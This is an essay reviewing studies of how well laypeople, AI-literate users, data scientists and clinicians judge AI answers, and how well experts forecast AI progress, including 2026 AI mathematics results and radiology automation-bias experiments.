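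### Whether to believe an answer

Users often see the model's answer and only need to judge whether it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people do this with how well the model's confidence predicts whether the answer is right. Confidence here is a probability that the model computes for its answer, which users don't normally see.

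The study had 301 US participants, most of whom had no special knowledge of the topics. Each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

Steyvers and colleagues measured sensitivity by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia, while the participants' confidence had an AUC of about 0.6 throughout. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these values correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the people. The models' internal confidence contained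 useful information about which answers were wrong, but most of it was lost in the written answers.

Participants were also too confident in the models' answers to the exam questions. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so anyone who expected a typical set of questions would have looked overconfident. The low AUC is stronger evidence, because a person can expect too much of a model overall and still tell its better answers from its worse ones.

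A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some answers had no explanation, only a line such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at judging whether those answers were correct, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation. In signal detection terms, the extra words changed response bias but not sensitivity.

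The statements of certainty also had a strong effect, and this one could be useful. Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example where "I am not sure" came with a low probability. People's estimates were better calibrated in those cases, and their AUC was higher. However, their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They could tell that the model was probably wrong but didn't know the right answer.

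Newer research suggests that such wording could help only to a limited extent. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measures of models' confidence and gives the example of a simulated model with an AUC of 0.71, which it describes as typical. If that model is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5%, it also withholds 52% of its right answers. A user who knew a model's confidence exactly would still believe many wrong answers or reject many right ones.

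These experiments show that laypeople are poor at predicting a model's individual successes and failures. None of them tested AI specialists as a separate group, so they don't show whether specialists are any better. There are, however, recorded forecasts by specialists of how good AI would become.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

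| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event, the domain experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The experts were clearly less wrong, but both groups did much worse than someone who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. The four questions are little more than one test, since anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have missed all of them.

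*AI forecasting two years in* describes an earlier miss of this kind, when actual scores on MATH and MMLU were far above what forecasters had thought likely. Its author had also underestimated progress, as had the experts the author talked to.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public was far less accurate and would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a formula that just continued existing trends.

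Part of the experts' lead on AI may come from a general tendency to expect progress in their own field. In climate technology, the domain experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but there it made them less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

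Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also close on two tests of programming and machine learning research. But they expected 62% on a test of cybersecurity skills, where the best model reached 82%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

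Respondents to the same survey also estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who said by 2030 predicted higher test scores over the next twelve months than the rest did, but their predictions were no more accurate. The survey had no comparison group of laypeople.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, asks specialists, superforecasters and the public the same questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted from August 18 to September 15, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which a human had already solved one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

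*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models on November 20, 2026, little more than fourteen months after the survey closed. The experts' 60% forecast for such a result by 2040 earns a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable. But it also implied a 40% chance that AI would take more than fourteen years or never succeed. Not all of these experts were technical. Of the 277 surveyed, 120 were computer scientists or worked in industry, and the rest were economists or research staff at policy think tanks.

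The panel's superforecasters have sometimes expected faster progress than its experts. In a survey from early 2026, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters predicted that AI would match them at forecasting in 2028, while experts predicted 2030 and the public predicted 2033. All three dates may be too late, because in July Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would match superforecasters in about six months.

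In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated the effect AI will have had on society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 (from 7.50 to 7.89), the experts' by 0.20 (from 7.86 to 8.06) and the public's by only 0.07 (from 7.18 to 7.25). Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but if AI matters as much as the experts expect, the public's forecast was the least accurate at the start and improved the least.

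### The mathematics of 2026

In late 2024, 59% of the researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues thought current AI systems lacked reasoning. Mathematics is a good area in which to test that view against later events, because a proof is a series of inferences and a computer can check each one.

Many observers remained cautious into 2026. Scientific American had written that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged that no single new result was "a world-beating breakthrough". In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

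On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. For 42%, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. By early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

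Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, which skeptics might say take more patience than insight to find. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Mathematicians were astonished by the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one of them "complete science fiction".

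If reasoning means logical inference, as it did in Højer and colleagues' questionnaire, then systems that write new, correct proofs of hard theorems can reason. Such proofs refute the view that no system of this kind could ever produce original mathematics, but they don't refute the researchers of 2024, who were judging older models.

Solving some open problems also doesn't mean that such a system can solve the next one. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, got a result on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Someone who read the 372 papers and then gave the model a 90% chance on a new problem would be making the kind of error that Vafa and colleagues describe.

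### Wrong about capability or wrong about understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. It appeared in September, a week after AI had "toppled one of math's biggest open problems", according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they complain that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

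The medallists are concerned with mathematicians' understanding, which mathematicians used to gain over years of talks, discussions and simplified proofs. They don't claim that the models lack an understanding of mathematics. They write that solving a famous problem has been "a certain sign" of new insights. The sign was reliable as long as people had to find the insight to reach the solution. Mancoridis and colleagues made a similar point about human exams.

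Some evidence suggests that the AI solutions still contain insights. The researchers who adapted the unit distance counterexample must have learned something from it. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognized a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two nearly unrelated problems and called the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 papers once they understand them. If he is right, the papers contain ideas that no human has yet fully grasped.

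Others doubt that human understanding is a fixed standard. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. His argument is about what mathematicians should count as understanding a result, and does not settle whether the machine that found the result understands it.

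A person can therefore be wrong about what a model can do without being wrong about whether it understands. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives a follower of Searle no reason to credit language models with understanding. But if he said in 2024 that they would never prove a major theorem because they understand nothing, he was wrong about the theorem and wrong to infer that prediction from his view that they understand nothing. Someone who takes the proof as conclusive evidence of understanding also assumes that a model can't prove a major theorem without understanding.

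The proofs are strong evidence of understanding on the graded functional accounts, because drawing valid conclusions from what one is told is a large part of understanding as those accounts define it. The accounts also suggest what to check next. A mathematician who understands a proof can usually say which step contains the main idea, notice when a lemma has been replaced with a similar but false one, and tell which neighboring problems the method won't solve. People who believe a model understands its proof should expect it to do these things too, and people who deny it should be willing to predict where the model will fail.

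## Whether knowing about AI improves judgement

Reasoning text gives people more evidence than a bare answer does, and technical knowledge seems like it should help them interpret it. Someone who knows how a model generates text might be able to see which of its steps mattered and which were filler.

### Reading reasoning text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a modest version of this skill by showing people a sentence from a model's reasoning text and asking which earlier sentence it depended on. The skill matters because people who credit a model with reasoning from one point to the next usually rely on text in which the second point seems to follow from the first.

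The researchers found the right answers by experimenting on the models. They deleted one earlier sentence, left all the others in place and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different from the original, the original had depended on the deleted one. In symbols, sentence s_c influences a later sentence s_t when

M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c)

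Here q is the problem, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The models always picked their most likely next token, so random variation couldn't have caused the difference. The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10, and the study used only clear cases (2 or lower, or 8 or higher). The researchers checked 200 of these ratings by hand and agreed with all 200.

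In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. After six sentences it writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose the sentence behind this from four earlier ones:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
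- D: a suggestion to start by understanding the components

The answer is C, although B is tempting because it is the only option that contains the number. Without B, the model could still find the 60 meters in the problem. Without C, its next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find", so it had apparently stopped listing facts and started to calculate. Participants even saw this new beginning as a hint.

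The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered 50 such questions, with a bonus for scoring in the top half. They got 29% right on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't help. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time.

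People did better when a model's steps depended on each other the way a person's would. In a problem about dance students, the model wrote, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Most participants correctly traced this step to the sentence in which the model set out to calculate 25% of 16.

The average also combines very different results for the two models in the study. Participants got 38% right for DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. The plausible story they found in Qwen3's text must therefore have led them away from the answer.

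None of the reader characteristics that the researchers measured made a detectable difference to scores. The 37 participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) scored about 28%, and the 31 without one scored about 30%. The 68 who were familiar with reasoning text scored 29%, and the 12 who weren't scored 30%. Scores were also unrelated to how often people used AI. Judging by the spread of scores, a STEM background is unlikely to raise them by more than two or three points. The result for familiarity is less certain, because with only 12 people in one group, the study could easily have missed a benefit of about four points.

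Levy and colleagues go further and call the failure universal, suggesting that not even exceptional reasoning ability would help. But they had no separate sample of AI researchers, used only school-level mathematics problems, and tested only two models, both open. An engineer who had spent weeks deleting sentences from such texts might have learned that announcements like "let me break this down" influence what follows. She could also run the deletion herself instead of relying on reading. Technical knowledge may improve judgment mainly because people who have it know which test to run.

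The test is also stricter than it needs to be for many purposes. The model would very likely have reached 540 meters with or without sentence C. A reader who chose B misjudged what the model would write next but could still have been right about whether to trust the answer.

### Trust in numbers and charts

Technical training can change what people take as a sign of intelligence. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 online workers who said they knew nothing about AI or programming. (XAI stands for explainable AI, which aims to make systems' decisions understandable to people.) A test confirmed the difference in knowledge, and the groups were similar in age and education.

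Participants imagined they were stranded space explorers and watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots ran the same program and made the same moves, but the commentary on the screen differed. One robot gave reasons in plain English, such as waiting for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves ("I will stand still"). The third displayed five unlabeled numbers, the program's estimates of how good each possible action was. The program always took the action with the highest number.

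Participants then ranked the robots on intelligence, on how confident they were in each robot's ability, and on three other qualities. Both groups' top choice overall was the robot that gave reasons, but they differed over the other two. Compared with the online workers, the students had about twice the odds of giving the numbers robot a higher rank.

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but they judged the numbers robot more intelligent. One wrote that it "seemed to know what it was doing", although the student didn't know what it would do. Dennett would find little support for attributing knowledge to the robot, because doing so didn't help the student predict anything.

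The students trusted the numbers robot's output because the numbers looked like something they could analyze, but some of the online workers were impressed because they couldn't understand it. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. As a group, the workers rated the three robots about equally intelligent, although they preferred the announcing robot to the numbers robot on every other quality.

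The numbers show which action the program rated highest but not why, yet many students also believed the numbers would help them diagnose faults. A few students worked out that each number stood for an action and that the program chose the action with the highest number, so their training had taught them something about the mechanism. But it seems to have given many more students a reason to trust anything that looked like a mechanism.

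The size of the effect is hard to judge because the ranking didn't allow ties, so someone who realized that all three robots were equally intelligent still had to put one first. The students were also far from technical experts. They had recently taken exams on the kind of algorithm the robots used, which may have made the numbers look more meaningful. A display of five numbers is also very different from a chatbot's fluent prose.

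Working professionals can make a similar mistake with their own tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists using two popular software packages that chart which factors drive a model's predictions. The model used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age.

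Researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with the charts. On average, each noticed 2.5 of six problems, and only four saw that something was wrong with the ages. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A survey of 197 data scientists gave similar results. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately explain what the scores on its main axis meant, and about half didn't understand them at all. Even so, about two-thirds considered the model ready for use. The researchers had scrambled the labels for some participants, so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they noticed something was wrong. But they were no more likely than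 those who saw the correct charts to voice suspicions about the model, and no less willing to use it.

Participants who had worked with machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience were also less willing to deploy the model. Every version of the survey used data with planted faults, so these participants may have recognized the faults, or they may just be stricter about any model. The study would have needed to include a sound model to tell which, but the more accurate reading of the charts suggests that at least some of the caution was informed.

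The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and there were exceptions. One participant with two months of experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no "red flags" in scrambled charts. Still, this is fairly good evidence that technical experience can improve judgment, at least when people are judging the kind of model they build. The study compared more and less experienced professionals, so it doesn't show how either group would compare with laypeople.

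### AI literacy and self-assessment

Most people who use AI will never train as data scientists, but they may have AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI literacy helps people judge how well they have done with a chatbot's help.

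In two studies, US adults worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) open beside each problem. They had to send it at least one message per problem. Afterward, they estimated how many they had got right. In the first study, 246 people averaged 13.0 correct answers but estimated 16.5. In the second, 245 people averaged 13.3 but estimated 17.1, even though the researchers had offered them extra money for an accurate estimate.

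The second study also had 207 people work without ChatGPT. They solved 9.7 problems on average and thought they had solved 13.6. ChatGPT therefore improved people's scores by between three and four problems but left their overestimation almost unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the headline of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

The participants who used ChatGPT then rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal of AI, and practical use. The table shows the correlations between technical understanding and the other measures, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

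| Correlation of self-rated technical understanding with | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Estimated score | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Overestimation (estimated minus actual score) | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence in each answer | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | −0.10 | −0.21 |

People who claimed to understand the technology better didn't score higher, but they thought they had. The effect is small, since someone whose self-rating was one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by less than one extra problem out of 20. The other two parts of the questionnaire had even weaker links to overestimation.

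The result in the last row of the table would be more worrying if it held up, because people who are equally confident in their right and wrong answers don't know which ones to double-check. In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding were reliably worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first study, the correlation was weaker and could easily have been due to chance.

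The evidence doesn't show that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have rated their literacy higher too. Literacy and estimated score were also both self-ratings, and some people rate themselves generously on everything. The researchers didn't give the questionnaire to the people who worked without ChatGPT. If those among them who claimed to know a lot about AI had also overestimated their scores, the link would probably have had little to do with using AI.

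The study's main finding is a reason to doubt the questionnaire. People who overestimate their score by almost four points right after attempting 20 problems may also misjudge their own AI literacy. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Their results on literacy concern how people judge themselves, not how they judge a machine's understanding or competence. But participants in the first study also estimated how many problems ChatGPT would solve on its own. Their average estimate was 16.5 before the task and 17.7 after it, although a few implausibly high answers seem to have distorted these figures. ChatGPT actually solved 13.65 on average. People therefore overestimated ChatGPT by about as much as they overestimated themselves, and working with it for 20 problems didn't make their estimates more accurate.

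The two errors were probably similar because many participants mostly passed on ChatGPT's answers. 59% said they had relied on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the reply. According to Aalto University, most users rarely sent more than one message per question, but the first study recorded 11,944 messages, or about 2.4 per problem, so some people must have sent many more. The published correlations don't compare literacy with estimates of ChatGPT's own score, so they can't show whether people who claimed more knowledge also overrated ChatGPT.

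GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably solve more than 17 of the problems. A literacy course that taught people to expect frequent mistakes in logic could therefore have made them worse judges by now.

### AI as magic

Knowing more about AI might also make people less eager to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy, defined as objective knowledge about AI, were typically more inclined to use it, contrary to what most people expect. This pattern appeared in data from different countries and in six further studies, according to the abstract reproduced in New Savanna's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025).

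Longoni's explanation in *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* is that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to require uniquely human qualities. They might feel this when a chatbot writes a moving poem, but not when it sorts a list of addresses. In line with this, the relation between literacy and receptivity depended on whether a task seemed to require such qualities.

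Weizenbaum expected people to lose their awe of a program once someone had explained it to them, but apparently even partial knowledge reduces that awe.

Losing that awe doesn't make someone a better judge, however. Receptivity is a willingness to use AI, and differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain the link between receptivity and AI literacy. Someone enchanted by a chatbot may still expect it to make mistakes, and someone who finds it dull and rarely uses it may believe everything it writes. The study therefore doesn't show that people who know less about AI overestimate its ability.

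The article suggests that explaining AI could make people use it less. This would help someone who asks a chatbot to do things it does badly, but hurt someone who uses it well. It could also be bad for business. The article was written for marketing researchers, and it says companies may benefit from "maintaining an aura of magic around AI". If so, the companies that know most about these systems have a commercial reason not to explain them.

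### Claimed and tested knowledge

Tully and colleagues studied what people know about AI, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people how much they thought they knew. The two can differ, since a regular user could truthfully say they are very familiar with chatbots and still believe, as many people in the 2025 US poll did, that chatbots look up their answers in a database.

Self-reports can also make literacy look more beneficial than it is. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at a US university and grouped them by how they used AI for academic writing. About 34% were "strategic" users, who used AI deliberately and checked its output, and 4.5% were "dependent" users, who let it do much of the thinking. The rest were "instrumental" or "dialogic" users. AI literacy predicted a student's type, while beliefs about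 how useful and easy AI is predicted how much the student relied on it.

Hossain takes this to mean that literacy directs the use of AI toward checking and evaluation rather than reducing it. That may be true, but the students were describing both their own knowledge and their own habits, and a student who likes to think of herself as careful will probably give careful-sounding answers about both. Nobody gave these students text with planted errors to see who would find them. Fernandes and colleagues did compare people's estimates with their actual results, and people who described themselves as literate looked slightly worse than everyone else.

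The survey also shows how a badly chosen outcome measure can mislead. Strategic users scored lowest on its measures of writing success. Hossain attributes this to the questions, which covered what students had achieved by using AI, so students who used it sparingly had less to report. In a study of judgment, similar questions could easily measure enthusiasm for AI instead of skill.

Testing people's knowledge avoids some of these problems, but an AI literacy test could give equal marks for facts that differ in how much they help people judge a model's answers. Suppose a lawyer learns that a language model writes by predicting the next token. The model produces both correct and wrong answers this way, so this fact gives her no reason to doubt one answer more than another. At most, it might make her more skeptical of all of them. If she learns instead that models sometimes invent court cases,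 she knows to check the citations first.

This may be why general background made so little difference in Levy and colleagues' experiment. People don't learn which sentence in a reasoning text influences the next one by getting a chemistry degree or using chatbots every day. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had experience closer to their task, and that experience was related to how well they did.

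### What kind of training might help

Correlations can't show that teaching people about AI makes them better judges. To show that, researchers have to teach some people and not others. The video experiment by Chen and colleagues came close, but the apparent improvement was only in noticing contradictions, which weren't a sign of error in that experiment.

Feedback may be more useful than explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects people's judgments of their own abilities. In one of the studies, Ma and colleagues found that people relied on AI more rationally when their confidence in their own answers was better calibrated. In another, with 249 participants, people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

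The people in Fernandes and colleagues' study were overconfident about work they had done with ChatGPT, which could lead them to accept too much of its output. But someone who is overconfident about her unaided ability may accept too little. A course that only warned against trusting AI could help the first group but make the second group's mistakes more frequent.

Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the system was gone. Real-time feedback reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

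Some students in Hossain's study said they had gradually moved from dependent toward strategic use of AI as they gained knowledge and experience. Such accounts are weak evidence, because people tend to see their past selves as more naive than they were, and nobody measured how well these students judged AI output before and after the change.

Researchers could run a better test fairly easily by randomly assigning people to take a lesson on how models work, to practice guessing whether a model's answers are right, with feedback, or to do neither. Everyone would then judge new answers, some right and some wrong, so that the researchers could measure sensitivity separately from response bias. The new answers should come from a current model, and ideally also from a second one that nobody had practiced on, since people might otherwise just memorize the weaknesses of a system that will soon be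 replaced.

Everyday use rarely provides this kind of feedback. A person who asks a chatbot about tax law may never learn that the answer was wrong, or may find out a year later. Professionals working in their own field can often recognize a wrong answer when they see it, and knowledge of AI can't replace that advantage.

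## Subject experts judging AI in their own field

The nurse in the earlier example can recognize bad advice about ibuprofen without knowing how a chatbot works, because she knows what the drug does. Subject experts can check the answer itself, so they should be better than other people at telling whether it is right.

Experts have this advantage only if they check, and checking takes effort. A doctor who examines an X-ray as closely with AI advice as without it saves no time, so she has a reason to look less closely. Programmers face the same trade-off when reviewing code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms. After the firms adopted AI agents that write code, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The reviewers were finding things to fix, but this took so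 much time that the firms' output grew less than the agents' productivity gains would suggest.

An answer can also influence the person who checks it. A radiologist who has just read "pneumonia" may look for signs of pneumonia and stop when she finds some. Psychologists call the influence of a first answer anchoring, and fluent writing may make it stronger. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, warns that an AI-written proof can look coherent but contain a false lemma or lack a necessary hypothesis. He adds that understanding a proof's content and judging its validity are separate skills. A mathematician could feel that she understood every line and still miss the error.

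Glickenstein relies on earlier research into how people read proofs, not on a test with AI-written proofs. Medicine has better experiments. The most useful ones give people both right and wrong advice, because an expert who rejects more wrong advice than a novice may be better at spotting errors or may just reject more advice overall.

### Radiologists with good and bad advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Internal and emergency doctors often look at such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had produced them and told the others that an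 experienced radiologist had.

The radiologists judged the advice better than the other doctors did. They rated wrong suggestions about 1.0 point lower than right ones, while the other doctors rated them only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists also rated the same advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from AI, but this had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Asking only for their opinions would therefore have wrongly suggested that they follow AI advice less readily than a colleague's.

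Wrong advice misled many doctors in both groups. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases with wrong advice right and another 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Radiologists were therefore right in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other doctors in about 38%. With good advice, radiologists were right about 90% of the time and the other doctors about 75%.

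Expertise therefore didn't make doctors less willing to accept advice in general. The radiologists did better than the other doctors whether the advice was good or bad, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart. Part of their lead probably comes from knowing more radiology, since a doctor who rejected a wrong suggestion could still misdiagnose the patient.

The doctors got half of the badly advised cases right, which is a poor result for the people best qualified to check the advice. Wrong suggestions hurt accuracy a lot when the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where X-ray readers are known to miss things. Nothing the researchers measured about the doctors predicted who would be misled. But doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some may have had doubts they didn't act on.

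Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Eleven were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and five were very experienced, with an average of more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They assigned mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

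The table puts the two experiments side by side. The figures for Gaube and colleagues are the estimates above.

| Participants | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors (Gaube and colleagues) | 75% | 38% |
| Radiologists (Gaube and colleagues) | 90% | 50% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 81% | 25% |
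| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 82% | 46% |

In the mammogram study, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the system's suggestion was right, but the very experienced ones overcame more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. We would expect this pattern if experience helps radiologists detect wrong suggestions without changing how willing they are to accept suggestions in general. Inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested a category that was too high.

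Even the very experienced radiologists barely improved on the supposed system's own accuracy by checking its suggestions. A reader who copied every suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have scored 70%, while the averages in the table imply a score of about 71% for the very experienced radiologists and 62% for the inexperienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists would therefore have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

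*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures can't be applied directly to hospitals, because the AI system was simulated. A real product should also be wrong much less than 30% of the time. Readers would then have fewer chances to be misled, but after weeks without seeing an error, they may be less alert to the next one. The 46% is also a rough figure, because it comes from only five very experienced readers.

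Neither experiment measured how the same doctors would have done without advice. The gap between how well they did with right advice and with wrong advice therefore combines how much right advice helped and how much wrong advice hurt.

### False alarms and missed findings

Other studies had the same people read images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Some scans showed harmless variations that the AI had wrongly marked as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

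The very experienced readers were no better than the beginners at these scans when they worked alone, but the false alarms didn't sway them. The figures cover only false alarms, so they don't show whether those readers would also have ignored a correct warning. They are also based on only 30 readings per group.

Experience protects people less when the AI fails to mark something. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Adnan Taib and colleagues in which experienced mammogram readers used a commercial AI tool. The tool missed the cancers on 14 mammograms. The readers found 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also searched these images slightly less with the tool.

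An expert can often dismiss an AI's false alarm quickly, because she only has to look closely at one spot in the image. To check that the AI hasn't missed anything, she has to search the whole image, which is the work she hoped it would save her. Both checks use the same subject knowledge, but the second takes much more effort.

The readers also did better on 14 mammograms that the tool had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them with the tool and 21% without it. Hall takes this as a sign that their skepticism about flagged findings was "reasonably well-calibrated". But the readers called fewer images suspicious in both sets of cases, so they may just have become less ready to call anything suspicious, which is a change in response bias. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, all ten readers read the cases first without the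 tool and then with it six weeks later, so some of the change could come from seeing the images a second time.

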